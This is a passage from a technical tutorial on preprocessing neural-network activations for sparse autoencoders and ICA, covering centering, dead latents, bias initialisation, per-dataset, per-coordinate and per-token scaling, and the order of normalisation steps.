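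The true mean is unknown, so the analyst subtracts a sample mean. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that this mixes the data points and can destroy the exact independence of the components, so it relies on a large sample. With N independent tokens, the error in the mean typically has length ‖σ‖/√N, or about 0.2% of ‖σ‖ for the 200,000 activations on which Delisle and Tan fitted their preprocessing. The real error is somewhat larger because tokens from the same text resemble each other, but it is still tiny.

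### Decoder bias and pre-encoder bias

An SAE can deal with the offset itself, because its decoder adds a bias vector b to every reconstruction. For any given latent values, the bias that minimises the squared error is

b = μ − W_dec z̄

where z̄ is the average of z over tokens. Substituting this into the error leaves ‖W_dec(z − z̄) − (x − μ)‖², which involves only centered activations. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, uses this fact to show that the optimal dictionary under an L1 penalty depends on the data only through their centered values. At the optimum, then, it makes no difference whether the analyst centers first. But training may not reach the optimum, and this depends partly on where the bias enters.

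In the basic SAE described earlier, the encoder subtracts the same vector that the decoder adds back. Bricken and colleagues call the subtracted vector a pre-encoder bias. They report that their SAE failed on toy problems without it, though they published no systematic comparison. Other SAEs only add the bias at the output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Anthropic, where Bricken and colleagues work, switched to an output-only bias in its research notes, *Circuits Updates* (2024). *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses this design. Both designs can compute the same functions, because b_enc can absorb the missing term −W_enc b, but they train differently. With an output-only bias, each latent's own encoder weights and bias must cancel the offset, and a dead latent normally receives no gradient to adjust them. All latents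 share a pre-encoder bias, so gradients through the active latents can update it for the dead ones too.

Explicit centering avoids the problem in either design. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) subtracted the mean from an image classifier's activations before training an output-only SAE on them, so that latents would describe variation around the average instead of a shared offset. Sharma used the same training mean for validation and all later experiments. Recomputing it for each dataset would change what a given latent value means.

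### How a large mean produces dead latents

Simon and colleagues give the fullest account of how a large mean affects SAE training. They trained SAEs with identical settings on language, vision, protein and genomic models. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold3. The layers with many dead latents had a few coordinates with large, nearly constant values on every token, unlike massive activations, which are large on only a few tokens.

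The damage is present before training starts. Let w be a latent's row of encoder weights. With all biases at zero, its pre-activation, the number that enters the ReLU, is

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The term w · μ is the same for every token, and only w · (x − μ) depends on the input. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A weight of 0.01 on that coordinate adds about 10 to a latent's pre-activation, so the latent fires on every token, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10, so it never fires. In a TopK SAE, a latent can also be dead even though its pre-activation is positive, if k other latents always have larger pre-activations.

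Simon and colleagues derive the share of dead latents from γ. Encoder weights start as random unit vectors, so across latents w · μ is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d. Across tokens, w · (x − μ) has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d. The dimension d cancels, which leaves only their ratio, γ. In 100,000 tokens, the largest upward fluctuation of a Gaussian quantity is about C = 4.26 standard deviations, and a latent that starts further below zero than this is dead. This gives

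share always below zero = Φ(−C/γ)

share never among the top k ≈ Φ(t − C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, and t depends on the fraction of latents that TopK keeps. For 64 out of 8,192, t is 2.42. At γ = 5, the formulas predict that 20% of latents are always below zero and 94% never reach the top 64. At γ = 15 the predictions are 39% and 98%, and about 98% of latents were indeed dead at the start on AlphaFold3. The limits for very large γ are 50% and 99.2%.

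γ also predicted the ranking of 454 combinations of model and layer well, with rank correlations of 0.82 for latents that are always below zero and 0.89 for those that never reach the top k. The formula predicts too many deaths where activations have heavy tails. At layer 29 of the protein model ESM3, the largest fluctuation is typically 8 standard deviations, enough to activate latents that would be dead on Gaussian data.

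### What centering changed in synthetic data and ESM3

To test the mechanism, Simon and colleagues generated 50-dimensional activations from 100 random feature directions, with exactly five features active at a time, and added a constant to one coordinate. At γ = 40, the uncentered SAE did not recover within 2 million training steps. Centering kept dead latents near zero throughout and reduced the reconstruction error about tenfold. The average cosine similarity between each true direction and its closest learned direction was 0.97 with centering and 0.38 without. The offset in these data is exactly constant, which is the ideal case for centering, so the results on real models matter more.

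At layer 24 of ESM3, where γ is about 8, around 75% of latents were dead at the end of training without centering. Simon and colleagues reduced this to about 25% with an auxiliary loss from Gao and colleagues, which trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. With centering, almost none were dead at any point in training. The extra latents were also useful. The table shows how many of 187 known biological concepts had a latent that identified them with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.7.

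| Latents in the SAE | Concepts found, uncentered | Concepts found, centered |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centered SAE found more concepts than an uncentered one four times its size.

Even after centering, a high learning rate or a strong sparsity penalty can kill latents during training. Many latents can also be dead from the start. In the genomic model Evo1, centering only reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 96% to 73%, because four principal components held 99% of the variance, a problem that calls for whitening.

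### When a learned bias is enough

Some practitioners consider explicit centering unnecessary. In the guide *Training SAEs* (last updated in November 2025), Stevens recommends starting the decoder bias at zero and not worrying about the mean, because an SAE with a pre-encoder bias can learn it.

This is true at the optimum, but Simon and colleagues found that training can take impractically long to reach it. On synthetic data with γ of 5 or less, the bias covered about 99% of the distance to the mean within 200,000 steps. After 2 million steps, it had covered about 90% at γ = 20 and only 50 to 70% at γ of 30 or more. When they held the bias fixed, latents that started below zero on every input stayed dead for the whole run.

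The bias is slow to learn the mean for two reasons. First, encoder weights multiply the input, so a small change in them has a large effect when the input is large, whereas a change in the bias has the same effect at any scale. Active latents therefore reproduce the mean long before the bias does. Second, little error then remains to push the bias towards the mean. With all weights frozen, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps at γ = 20, but in normal training it had reached only 87% after a million.

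The absolute length of the mean matters as well as γ. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have γ near 15, and about 98% of latents were dead at the start of training on each. But the mean's length is about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead on AlphaFold3, compared with 83% on ESM3.

As the latents that reproduce the mean shrink again during training, they can take others below zero with them. The auxiliary loss prevents much of this at moderate γ. It doesn't make the bias learn faster, and because it also applies a ReLU, it gives no gradient to latents already below zero. At γ of 30 or more, most dead latents were below zero from the start, so the loss helps less.

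Stevens's advice therefore holds when the encoder subtracts the bias, γ is low and training is long enough. GPT-2 and Pythia meet these conditions, and centering made little difference for either model. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried. The advice fails for many protein and vision models.

Anthropic's 2024 recipe starts both biases at zero and adds the decoder bias only at the output, yet it leaves fewer than 1% of latents dead. This may not be a counterexample, because Anthropic counts a latent as dead only if it stays inactive for 10 million samples, whereas Simon and colleagues test on 100,000. The language models presumably also had low γ, though the notes don't report it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) still starts the decoder bias at zero, but uses a sample of activations to set each latent's encoder bias so that the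 latent fires at a chosen rate. This cancels w · μ separately for every latent, so it has much of the same effect as centering without subtracting a mean.

Estimating μ takes one pass over a small sample, so there's little reason to rely on training to find it. Simon and colleagues set the pre-encoder bias to this estimate before training, which is equivalent to centering and keeps the SAE's inputs and outputs in the original units.

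### Arithmetic mean or geometric median

The arithmetic mean minimizes the sum of squared distances to the data. The geometric median minimizes the sum of unsquared distances, so a distant token has much less influence on it. In the two-feature example, the outliers more than double the second coordinate of the mean but leave the geometric median at (0, 0), where most of the tokens are.

Simon and colleagues found that the choice hardly mattered on 15 of their 19 models. On the other four, outlier tokens made the arithmetic mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. For each of these models, the table gives the percentage of latents that were dead before training, at the layer where the choice mattered most.

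| Model and layer | No centering | Arithmetic mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B, layer 3 | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 4 | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT, layer 16 | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large, layer 20 | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In three of the four models, subtracting the arithmetic mean was worse than not centering, because it gave ordinary tokens a large offset. The geometric median needed only 500 tokens. Trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme values, worked equally well, so robustness to outliers matters more than the formula.

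*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* also credits part of its success to starting the bias at the geometric median, although it changed several other things at the same time and suggests that the mean may have been just as good. In some of its SAEs, the trained bias was closer to the geometric median than to the mean. A possible explanation is that the best bias is μ − W_dec z̄, the mean activation minus the average contribution of the latents, which is the activation of a token with no active latents. In the two-feature example, this point is (0, 0), which is also the geometric median, whereas the mean is (0.56, 0.08). In a real model with thousands of features, almost no token has all of them off, so the geometric median will match this point less closely.

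The geometric median is a good starting point for an SAE's bias but the wrong center for ICA. Subtracting a vector m other than the mean μ leaves a second-moment matrix of Σ + (μ − m)(μ − m)ᵀ, so part of the offset remains. Before whitening, an analyst should remove the outliers and then subtract the arithmetic mean of the remaining tokens. The order of the steps also matters because the geometric median is equivariant only under shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, not when data are stretched unequally. Simon and colleagues incorrectly call it affine-equivariant.

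### What centering removes

Centering is reversible as long as the analyst keeps μ, but it changes what a feature strength of zero means, from the feature being absent to the feature being at its average level.

Centering hardly matters for rare features. If a feature has strength 1 on 1% of tokens, its centered strength is 0.99 on those tokens and −0.01 on the rest. But a feature with strength 1 on 90% of tokens has a mean of 0.9, so its centered strength is 0.1 on those tokens and −0.9 on the rest. The large, rare values now mark the tokens where the feature is missing, so a sparse method will tend to find the feature's absence.

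A learned bias leads to the same result. Suppose the feature has unit direction a. With a bias of zero, an SAE can represent it with a latent that has direction a and is active on 90% of tokens, for an average L1 penalty of 0.9λ. If a is added to the bias, a latent with direction −a that is active on the other 10% of tokens gives the same reconstructions with a penalty of 0.1λ. The second solution has the lower penalty whenever the feature is active on more than half of all tokens. Dorrell derives a related threshold for mutually exclusive categories. Sparse dictionary learning can keep them as stable latents, whatever the angles between their directions, if each applies to fewer than half of the tokens.

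So in a corpus that is 90% English, an SAE is more likely to have a latent for "not English" than one for "English". It may have neither. French tokens always lack the English feature, so a latent for French could include minus the English direction in its decoder direction. Adding that decoder direction to the activations to make a model write French would then also suppress English, which the analyst may not want.

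ICA is less sensitive to this, because its components have no fixed sign. A feature that is on for 90% of tokens has the same excess kurtosis as one that is on for 10%, and the component is the same in both cases. But when the feature is on for 90% of tokens, the most extreme scores belong to the tokens without it, and an analyst who reads only those tokens would label the component by the feature's absence.

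Features that vary in strength on most tokens take both positive and negative values after centering, so an SAE needs two opposite latents for each. Dorrell shows that the training objective alone can produce such pairs when the data vary along a single line. Each opposite pair that Sun and colleagues found among dense latents may therefore represent a single feature.

Centering removes any feature that is equally strong on every token. For example, if the corpus contains only Python code, whatever represents "this is code" becomes part of μ. To find that feature, the analyst needs a corpus that also contains text that isn't code.

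Some methods, such as non-negative matrix factorisation, can't use centered data. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a data matrix by the product of two matrices without negative entries, so it suits activations taken after a ReLU, which are never negative. Centering gives every coordinate that varies some negative values, which sums of non-negative terms can't reproduce. Like an SAE, a variant called semi-non-negative factorisation keeps the strengths non-negative but allows directions with negative entries, so it can use centered data.

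### Which mean to subtract

Centering usually subtracts a single mean computed over all tokens, and each layer needs its own mean. γ can differ greatly between layers. With the same SAE settings, the share of dead latents ranged from under 20% to over 80% across ESM3's layers, so a check at one layer is weak evidence about the others.

A global mean can leave offsets between groups of tokens. If a fraction p of the data has mean μ₁ and the rest has mean μ₂, the covariance after global centering is

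average covariance within the groups + p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₂)(μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ

The covariance of activations pooled from several groups has the same form as the uncentered second-moment matrix, in that it is the sum of a within-group covariance and a term that depends on the group means. If the group means are far apart, the leading direction of the pooled covariance just separates the groups. Subtracting each group's own mean removes the term that causes this.

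Groups can be positions in the text. GPT-2, for example, adds a learned vector for each position to its token embeddings, so its average activation depends on position. Subtracting a separate mean for each position would remove that dependence, along with any feature that tracks position alone. These means are also harder to estimate, because 200,000 activations from 128-token passages include only about 1,560 per position, which raises the typical error in each mean to 2.5% of ‖σ‖.

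The clearest case for group means involves two types of data. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for describing images using CLIP, a model that maps images and texts to vectors in a shared space. The method approximates an image's vector by a sparse, non-negative combination of the vectors for 15,000 common words and two-word phrases. Bhalla and colleagues require non-negative weights because most concepts have no meaningful negative; it is unclear, for instance, what the opposite of "tiger" would be.

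The method would fail without centering. Bhalla and colleagues found that CLIP's image vectors lie in one narrow cone and its text vectors in another. Pairs of images have clearly positive cosine similarities, as do pairs of texts, but similarities between an image and a text are closer to zero. Any sum of text vectors with positive weights stays inside the text cone, so it can't come close to an image vector. Subtracting a single mean computed over both images and texts wouldn't help, because it would leave the two groups on opposite sides of zero.

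SpLiCE therefore subtracts a separate mean from each group:

1. From the image's vector, subtract the average image vector, estimated on the MSCOCO collection of captioned photographs, and rescale the result to length one.
2. From each concept's vector, subtract the average over the concept vocabulary, and again rescale to length one.
3. Find a sparse set of non-negative weights whose combined concept vector has a high cosine similarity with the centered image.
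4. To get back to CLIP's space, rescale the combination to length one, add the image mean and rescale once more.

The resulting concepts describe how an image differs from an average MSCOCO photograph. If half of the MSCOCO photographs show people, an image without people has a negative strength for "person" after centering. Non-negative weights can't express this unless the vocabulary contains a word such as "deserted". An image with people also gets less weight on "person" than it would if the reference photographs rarely showed people.

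Subtracting a separate mean from each group also removes any real difference in average content between the groups. If photographs show outdoor scenes more often than the vocabulary mentions them, that difference disappears along with the gap between the cones. This loss matters little for SpLiCE, because the gap itself contains no information about any particular image. Centering each language separately would be a poor choice for an analyst looking for the features that distinguish French from English.

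## Scaling by dataset, by coordinate or by token

Centering does not standardize the size of the activations, which *Gemma Scope* found to vary by orders of magnitude between places in the same model. An analyst can rescale them by one constant for the whole dataset, a factor for each coordinate or a factor for each token. The choice affects ICA and SAEs differently.

### One constant for the whole dataset

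Multiplying all activations by a constant c has no effect on ICA, because whitening divides it out again. It does affect an SAE with an L1 penalty. Suppose an SAE has latents z and reconstruction x̂ on the original data. To do the same job on cx, it needs latents cz, because its decoder columns must have length one and so can't absorb the factor. The loss becomes

‖cx − cx̂‖² + λ‖cz‖₁ = c² [‖x − x̂‖² + (λ/c)‖z‖₁]

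The factor c² doesn't change which SAE has the lowest loss, so training on cx with penalty λ is equivalent to training on x with penalty λ/c. The squared error grows with the square of the scale, but the penalty grows only linearly. At a fixed λ, an SAE trained on activations with larger norms therefore has a weaker effective penalty and usually more active latents.

Using a λ chosen for a different scale can leave an SAE with no active latents. If an analyst takes λ = 5 from a recipe that scales activations to length 64 and uses it on activations of length one, λ is far too large, since the equivalent value is 5/64, or about 0.08. With λ = 5, a latent is active only if the activation minus the bias has a component greater than λ/2 = 2.5 along the latent's decoder direction. Two vectors of length one are never more than 2 apart, so the best SAE has no active latents.

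Other sparsity penalties depend on scale differently. The SAEs in *Gemma Scope* use the JumpReLU activation and penalise L0, which doesn't change when the data grow. By the same argument, multiplying the data by c then has the same effect as dividing λ by c², so a layer with activations 100 times as long needs a λ 10,000 times as large. The JumpReLU thresholds must also grow by a factor of c, and so must the bandwidth used to estimate their gradients during training.

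Anthropic's 2025 recipe uses tanh(4z) as the penalty for a latent with strength z and a decoder column of length one. The penalty is roughly proportional to z, like L1, when z is far below 1/4, and nearly constant, like L0, when z is far above 1/4. Changing λ alone therefore cannot compensate for rescaling the activations.

TopK SAEs have no penalty, so scaling the activations by c multiplies their whole loss by c² and leaves the best dictionary unchanged. Scale still affects training. Adam, the usual optimiser, adjusts for the size of the gradients, so each parameter moves by at most roughly the learning rate per step. The best encoder and decoder weights are the same at any scale, but the best biases are c times as large. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, a bias coordinate can move by only about 6 in 20,000 steps, which is far too little if the mean of that coordinate is 1,000. If the activations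 are tiny, a single step can overshoot the best bias.

### Conventions for the constant

Published recipes fix the constant in different ways, and their other settings assume it.

| Recipe | What the constant fixes | Settings that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Mean length √d | L1 penalty, λ = 5 by default |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Mean length √d | tanh penalty, λ = 20 by default; bandwidth 2 |
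| *Gemma Scope* | Mean squared length 1 | L0 penalty with various λ; bandwidth and initial threshold 0.001 |

Anthropic chose its convention so that the same λ would mean the same thing for transformers of different sizes. *Gemma Scope* uses a different convention, intended to let settings transfer between layers and between parts of a layer. For d = 4,096, the two conventions differ by a factor of about 64.

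Neither convention guarantees equal sparsity at the same λ. In Anthropic's 2024 results from small models, λ = 5 gave an average of 33 active latents on one residual stream, and 39 and 70 on activations from two feed-forward layers. A simple calculation suggests when each convention should work. If an activation of length √d is the sum of n perpendicular features of equal strength, each feature has strength √(d/n), which stays constant only if n grows in proportion to d. If the activation has length one, each feature has strength 1/√n, which stays constant if n does.

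Outliers also affect the conventions differently. In the earlier example of one long activation among 1,000, the root-mean-square length is 3.3 but the mean length is 1.1. Fixing the mean squared length would shrink ordinary activations to about a third of the intended size. *Gemma Scope* avoids part of this problem by excluding start markers.

Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the open-source SAELens library, recommends the normalisation setting "expected_average_only_in" to match Anthropic's setup. Its L1 and JumpReLU examples use this setting, but its TopK and BatchTopK examples omit it. The derivation above suggests why TopK needs it less. An analyst who copies the L1 example's λ of 5 should also copy this setting.

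After training, the scaling constant can be folded into the SAE's parameters. If the SAE was trained on cx, dividing all its biases and thresholds by c makes it work directly on x, with the same encoder weights and decoder directions. *Gemma Scope* rescales its trained parameters for this purpose. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) likewise folds the mean and standard deviation of a sample of activations into the trained weights.

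A single scaling constant isn't enough when one SAE is trained on several layers. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one SAE on activations from every layer of a model. In the Pythia models, the average length of the activation vectors increases from layer to layer, so a plain squared error would mostly measure how well the SAE reconstructs the late layers. Lawson and colleagues standardised the activations and used the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which divides the squared error by the variance, as the training loss. An analyst could instead give each layer its own constant.

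### Standardising each coordinate

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives it a variance of one. For an SAE, this is equivalent to weighting the squared error in coordinate j by 1/σⱼ², so low-variance coordinates count as much as high-variance ones.

In the two-feature example, the standard deviations are 1.51 and 0.24. Dividing by them turns the feature directions into

a₁ = (3.31, 0) and a₂ = (0.40, 3.33)

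The cosine between the two features falls from 0.6 to 0.12, so the angle between them widens from 53 to 83 degrees. Their lengths were 5 and 1 and are now almost equal. This is a clear improvement for sparse dictionary learning, because the features now barely overlap and contribute about the same variance.

But the improvement depends on the choice of axes. Suppose a second network stores the same information, but with every vector rotated by 45 degrees. Each of its coordinates mixes the original two, and their standard deviations are 1.10 and 1.06. Dividing by these numbers changes almost nothing. Afterwards, the cosine is 0.58 and one feature direction is still five times as long as the other.

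Scaling by coordinate makes most sense where individual coordinates have a meaning, such as the neurons inside a feed-forward layer, each of which has its own activation function. The case for it is less clear in the residual stream. Layers apply weight matrices to the stream, and these could absorb a rotation, so its axes have no obvious special role. But massive activations stay in the same few coordinates, which shows that the axes are not all equivalent in trained models.

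Standardisation gives every coordinate the same variance, so if d is 4,096, two outlier coordinates hold only about 0.05% of the total. But the outliers determine the standard deviation of those coordinates. A coordinate that reaches 2,600 on one token in 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 82, and dividing by that turns an ordinary value of 0.2 into 0.002, which practically removes the coordinate's contribution on ordinary tokens. For coordinates that hardly vary, dividing by a tiny standard deviation amplifies noise. Removing outlier tokens first and setting a minimum for σⱼ mostly fixes both problems.

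Standardisation also leaves full ICA unaffected, because any invertible linear map applied before whitening changes the whitened data only by a rotation, and ICA already searches over all rotations. It does affect analyses that keep only the leading principal components, because it changes which directions those are.

### Dividing each activation by its length

Per-token normalisation replaces x with x/‖x‖. Unlike the other two operations, it isn't linear, because it divides every token by a different number. If x = As without noise, then

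x/‖x‖ = A (s/‖As‖)

The feature directions in A are unchanged, and a feature that was off stays off. Only the strengths change, but each one now depends on every other feature that is active on the same token. The two-feature example shows how much this can matter:

| Features on | Activation | Length | New strength of feature 1 | New strength of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (5, 0) | 5 | 0.20 | 0 |
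| 2 only | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | (5.6, 0.8) | 5.66 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Before normalisation, feature 2 has strength 1 whenever it is on. Afterwards, it has strength 1 when it is on alone and about 0.18 when feature 1 is also on. An SAE latent for feature 2 would seem to respond strongly to some texts and weakly to others, and an L1 penalty or a threshold might remove the weak activations. Feature 1's normalised strength hardly depends on whether feature 2 is on, because feature 1 supplies most of the length whenever it is on.

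Normalisation also breaks ICA's assumption of independence. The two features were independent before it, but afterwards feature 2 has an average strength of 0.018 when feature 1 is on and 0.1 when it is off. If the tokens at (0, 0), which have no direction, stay where they are, the two strengths have a correlation of about −0.09. ICA returns uncorrelated scores, so it can no longer recover both directions exactly.

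Normalising by length should distort real activations less, because many features contribute to their length. If n perpendicular features of equal strength are active, switching on one more lowers the normalised strength of the others by 29% when n is 1 but only 1% when n is 50. The risk is that a feature much stronger than the rest will shrink the others when it switches on. Normalising also completely removes any feature that makes the activation longer without changing its direction.

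Normalising each token's length does prevent any one token from dominating the statistics. In the example with one activation of length 100 among 1,000, that activation's share of the summed squared length falls from 91% to 0.1%. But tokens with massive activations still point in nearly the same direction, so they remain a tight cluster that ICA can pick out as a component and that SAEs may use latents to represent.

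Normalisation also helps with diagnosis. Simon and colleagues use γ to predict dead latents, but when they computed it without normalisation, it ranked the layers of the vision model DINOv3-7B in the wrong order, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between γ and dead latents. The layers with the worst offsets also had the most variable activation lengths, which inflated the measured variation and made γ small. Simon and colleagues argue that length can't itself cause dead latents in a TopK SAE, because rescaling a token multiplies all its pre-activations by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. This holds at the start of training, when the biases are zero, but later a fixed bias matters more on short activations than on long ones.

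Dividing each token's activation vector by its length isn't a linear operation, so an analyst can't fold it into the SAE's weights. To put a reconstruction back into the model, the analyst has to store each token's length and multiply the reconstruction by it. The description of a token then consists of its active latents plus its length, which no latent represents.

Capping the latents also reduces the influence of length. If a function such as tanh keeps every latent below 1 and the decoder columns can have any length, the L1 penalty no longer grows with the activation's length. The decoder columns must then encode the lengths, and a feature that occurs at several strengths may need several latents with the same direction. The SAE could also shrink the penalty by combining tiny latents with very long columns, so training needs to add noise that masks tiny values.

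### How it relates to the model's own normalisation

The main argument for dividing by length is that the model does it too. Most recent transformers apply an operation called RMSNorm before each attention and feed-forward layer:

RMSNorm(x) = √d · (x/‖x‖) ⊙ g

Here g is a learned vector of gains, one for each coordinate, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The layer's output therefore depends on the direction of x but not its length. The older LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, first subtracts the average of the activation's d coordinates and adds a learned bias at the end.

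Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of each activation's coordinates, then divide the result by its length. This is LayerNorm without the learned gains and bias and without the factor √d. They also compute reconstruction errors on the normalised activations, so an error of 10% of the length counts equally for long and short activations. These errors are not comparable with errors in the original units.

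In a model with LayerNorm, subtracting the mean of an activation vector's coordinates loses nothing the next layer could use, because LayerNorm subtracts that mean anyway. RMSNorm doesn't, so with RMSNorm the subtraction removes the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which the model may be using. This is only one direction among thousands, but there is no reason to remove it.

The learned gains g complicate the argument slightly, because a layer receives the normalised activation multiplied by g, which stretches some coordinates relative to others. Reproducing this exactly would require using one layer's gains, but every later layer that takes input from the residual stream has its own.

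Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, swapped either the directions or the lengths of activations between random pairs of tokens to measure how much each affects a model's output. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths, as measured by KL divergence. This is strong evidence that direction matters more on typical tokens, though the comparison is somewhat lopsided because two random tokens usually have very different directions, while their lengths may be similar.

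An activation's length also affects how much later layers can change its direction. Each layer computes its output from a normalised copy of the activation but adds that output to the activation itself. If a layer adds a vector of length 1, it can turn an activation of length 10 by up to 5.7 degrees but one of length 100 by only 0.6 degrees. Normalising activations during preprocessing hides this difference, which matters to an analyst studying how information survives from layer to layer.

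### Removing length from the encoder only

Naihin and Stambler propose a compromise in which the SAE still reconstructs the original activation, but length has less influence on which latents activate. An ordinary encoder row w gives the score w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w), so every score grows with the length of x. This matters especially in BatchTopK SAEs, where tokens compete for a shared budget of active latents and long activations can take more than their share. Naihin and Stambler replace the score with

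e^b ‖x‖^a cos(x, w) + b_enc

where x is the activation after subtracting the decoder bias, and training learns a and b. The score uses only direction when a = 0 and is an ordinary inner product, up to a constant factor, when a = 1.

In one experiment, SAEs with 65,536 latents were trained on 500 million tokens from layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. The exponent a sets how strongly a latent's score depends on the activation's length. It started at 0 and settled at about 0.26 during training, so an activation ten times as long gets a score only 1.8 times as high before the bias is added. When each latent had its own exponent, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. Fixing a at 0 failed because the latents then carried no information about length, which the decoder needs to rebuild activations at full length even if later layers ignore it.

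Both encoders reconstructed equally well, with an FVU of about 0.23. They differed most clearly when Naihin and Stambler classified texts using the single best latent. Average accuracy over eight datasets rose from 66.7% to 80.8% with one shared exponent and 81.3% with separate ones. Accuracy improved most for identifying the language of a text and recognising code. Only sentiment classification was better with the ordinary SAE, by 3.5 points, possibly because length carries some information about sentiment. The new encoder also lost its advantage in some deep layers of models with LayerNorm.

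Naihin and Stambler attribute the gain to latents in the ordinary SAE that detect little except activation length. The ordinary SAE's latents with no counterpart in the new SAE were 22 times as active on the longest quarter of activations as on the shortest quarter. The ratio was 4.7 for the new SAE's latents with no counterpart in the ordinary one. Reweighting the loss so that long activations no longer dominated the gradients barely reduced the gap in accuracy, which suggests that the scores themselves cause most of it.

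The ordinary SAE's FVU was 185 on the longest quarter of activations, which seems inconsistent with 0.23 overall, since those activations normally hold much of the variance. The two figures presumably use different averages. The new encoder also improved accuracy by 5 to 7 points under plain TopK, which selects latents for each token separately, so that length alone can't change the order of the scores. Part of the benefit may therefore come from another change, such as giving every encoder row length one. A language model could explain about 20% of the latents in every version, so the new latents match familiar concepts more often but aren't easier to explain on average.

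### Variable length and heavy tails in ICA

For ICA, variable length causes a different problem, because it can make the data look full of features when there are none. A Gaussian scale mixture is a simple model of this:

x = r g

Here g is a Gaussian vector with the same variance in every direction, and r is a positive random number that multiplies the whole vector. There are no features in these data. Yet the scores along any direction have an excess kurtosis of

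3 · Var(r²) / (mean of r²)²

If r is 1 on half of the tokens and 3 on the other half, the excess kurtosis is 1.92. Each direction mixes a narrow Gaussian with a wide one, and the mixture has heavier tails than a single Gaussian.

ICA looks for directions with non-Gaussian scores, but here all directions are equally non-Gaussian, so no rotation is better than another and the components it returns are arbitrary. *Natural Image Coding in V1* explains that a distribution unchanged by rotation can have any distribution of vector lengths, but its coordinates are independent only if it is Gaussian. For any other distribution of this kind, no linear map produces the independent components that ICA assumes.

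Dividing each vector by its length solves the problem in this case. The points are then spread evenly over a sphere, with an excess kurtosis of −6/(d + 2) in every direction. For d = 4,096 that is −0.0015, practically the same as for a Gaussian, so there are no longer any misleading heavy tails for ICA to find.

Radial Gaussianization, which Siwei Lyu and Eero Simoncelli developed for natural images, is a more exact remedy. It whitens the data and then rescales each vector so that the lengths are distributed as they would be for a Gaussian. *Temporal Adaptation Enhances Efficient Contrast Gain Control on Natural Images* describes a generalisation, radial factorization, as the best way to remove redundancy by changing length alone. In high dimensions, simply scaling every vector to the same length comes close to the same result, because the lengths of Gaussian vectors vary little. With 4,096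 coordinates of variance one, the length is about 64, with a standard deviation of only 0.7.

Real activations presumably combine features with variation in length, and the shared factor r raises the kurtosis in every direction. With the values of r above, a feature that is on for 10% of tokens goes from an excess kurtosis of 5.1 to 10.3, an equal blend of two such features from 2.6 to 6.1, and a direction with only Gaussian noise from 0 to 1.9. The isolated feature still has the highest excess kurtosis, so ICA can still find it, but positive excess kurtosis no longer shows that a component is meaningful.

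This argument assumes that the analyst whitens the data before dividing each activation by its length. Otherwise, the division can create heavy tails. For example, Gaussian data might have 97% of their variance along one direction and the rest spread evenly over thousands of others. An activation's length then depends mostly on its value along the dominant direction. When that value is near zero, the activation is short, and dividing by its length magnifies its values along the other directions. This raises the excess kurtosis along those directions from zero to about 5.8.

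ICA pipelines that normalise first and whiten later, such as Liu and Han's, could run into this problem. They normalise first because it makes the ICA search converge more reliably. A simple check is to compute the excess kurtosis along random directions of the whitened data. A random direction mixes many features, so its scores should be nearly Gaussian if the features are independent. Clearly positive excess kurtosis along most random directions suggests that tokens still differ in overall scale.

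### Centering before or after normalising

The order of centering and per-token normalisation affects the result. An activation x is the sum μ + δ, where μ is the mean and δ is the token's deviation from it.

Centering first and then normalising gives δ/‖δ‖. All activations end up at distance one from the old mean, however close to it or far from it they were. In the two-feature example, a token with no features lies 0.57 from the mean and a token with both features lies 5.09 from it. After this treatment the two are exact opposites of equal length:

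(−0.99, −0.14) and (0.99, 0.14)

The token with neither feature now looks as distinctive as the token with both. The data also need centering again before ICA, because their new mean is (−0.70, −0.02).

Normalising first has a much milder effect if the mean is long compared with the deviations. To a good approximation,

x/‖x‖ ≈ (μ + δ⊥)/‖μ‖

where δ⊥ is the part of δ perpendicular to μ. Centering then leaves δ⊥/‖μ‖. Every token is divided by nearly the same number, so large deviations stay large and small ones stay small. The mean acts as a ballast that keeps the lengths almost equal.

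Suppose the network in the two-feature example has a third coordinate that is always 100. After per-token normalisation, feature 2 is only 0.2% weaker when feature 1 is also on, compared with 82% weaker without the constant coordinate. The normalisation is then nearly the same as multiplying the whole dataset by 1/100.

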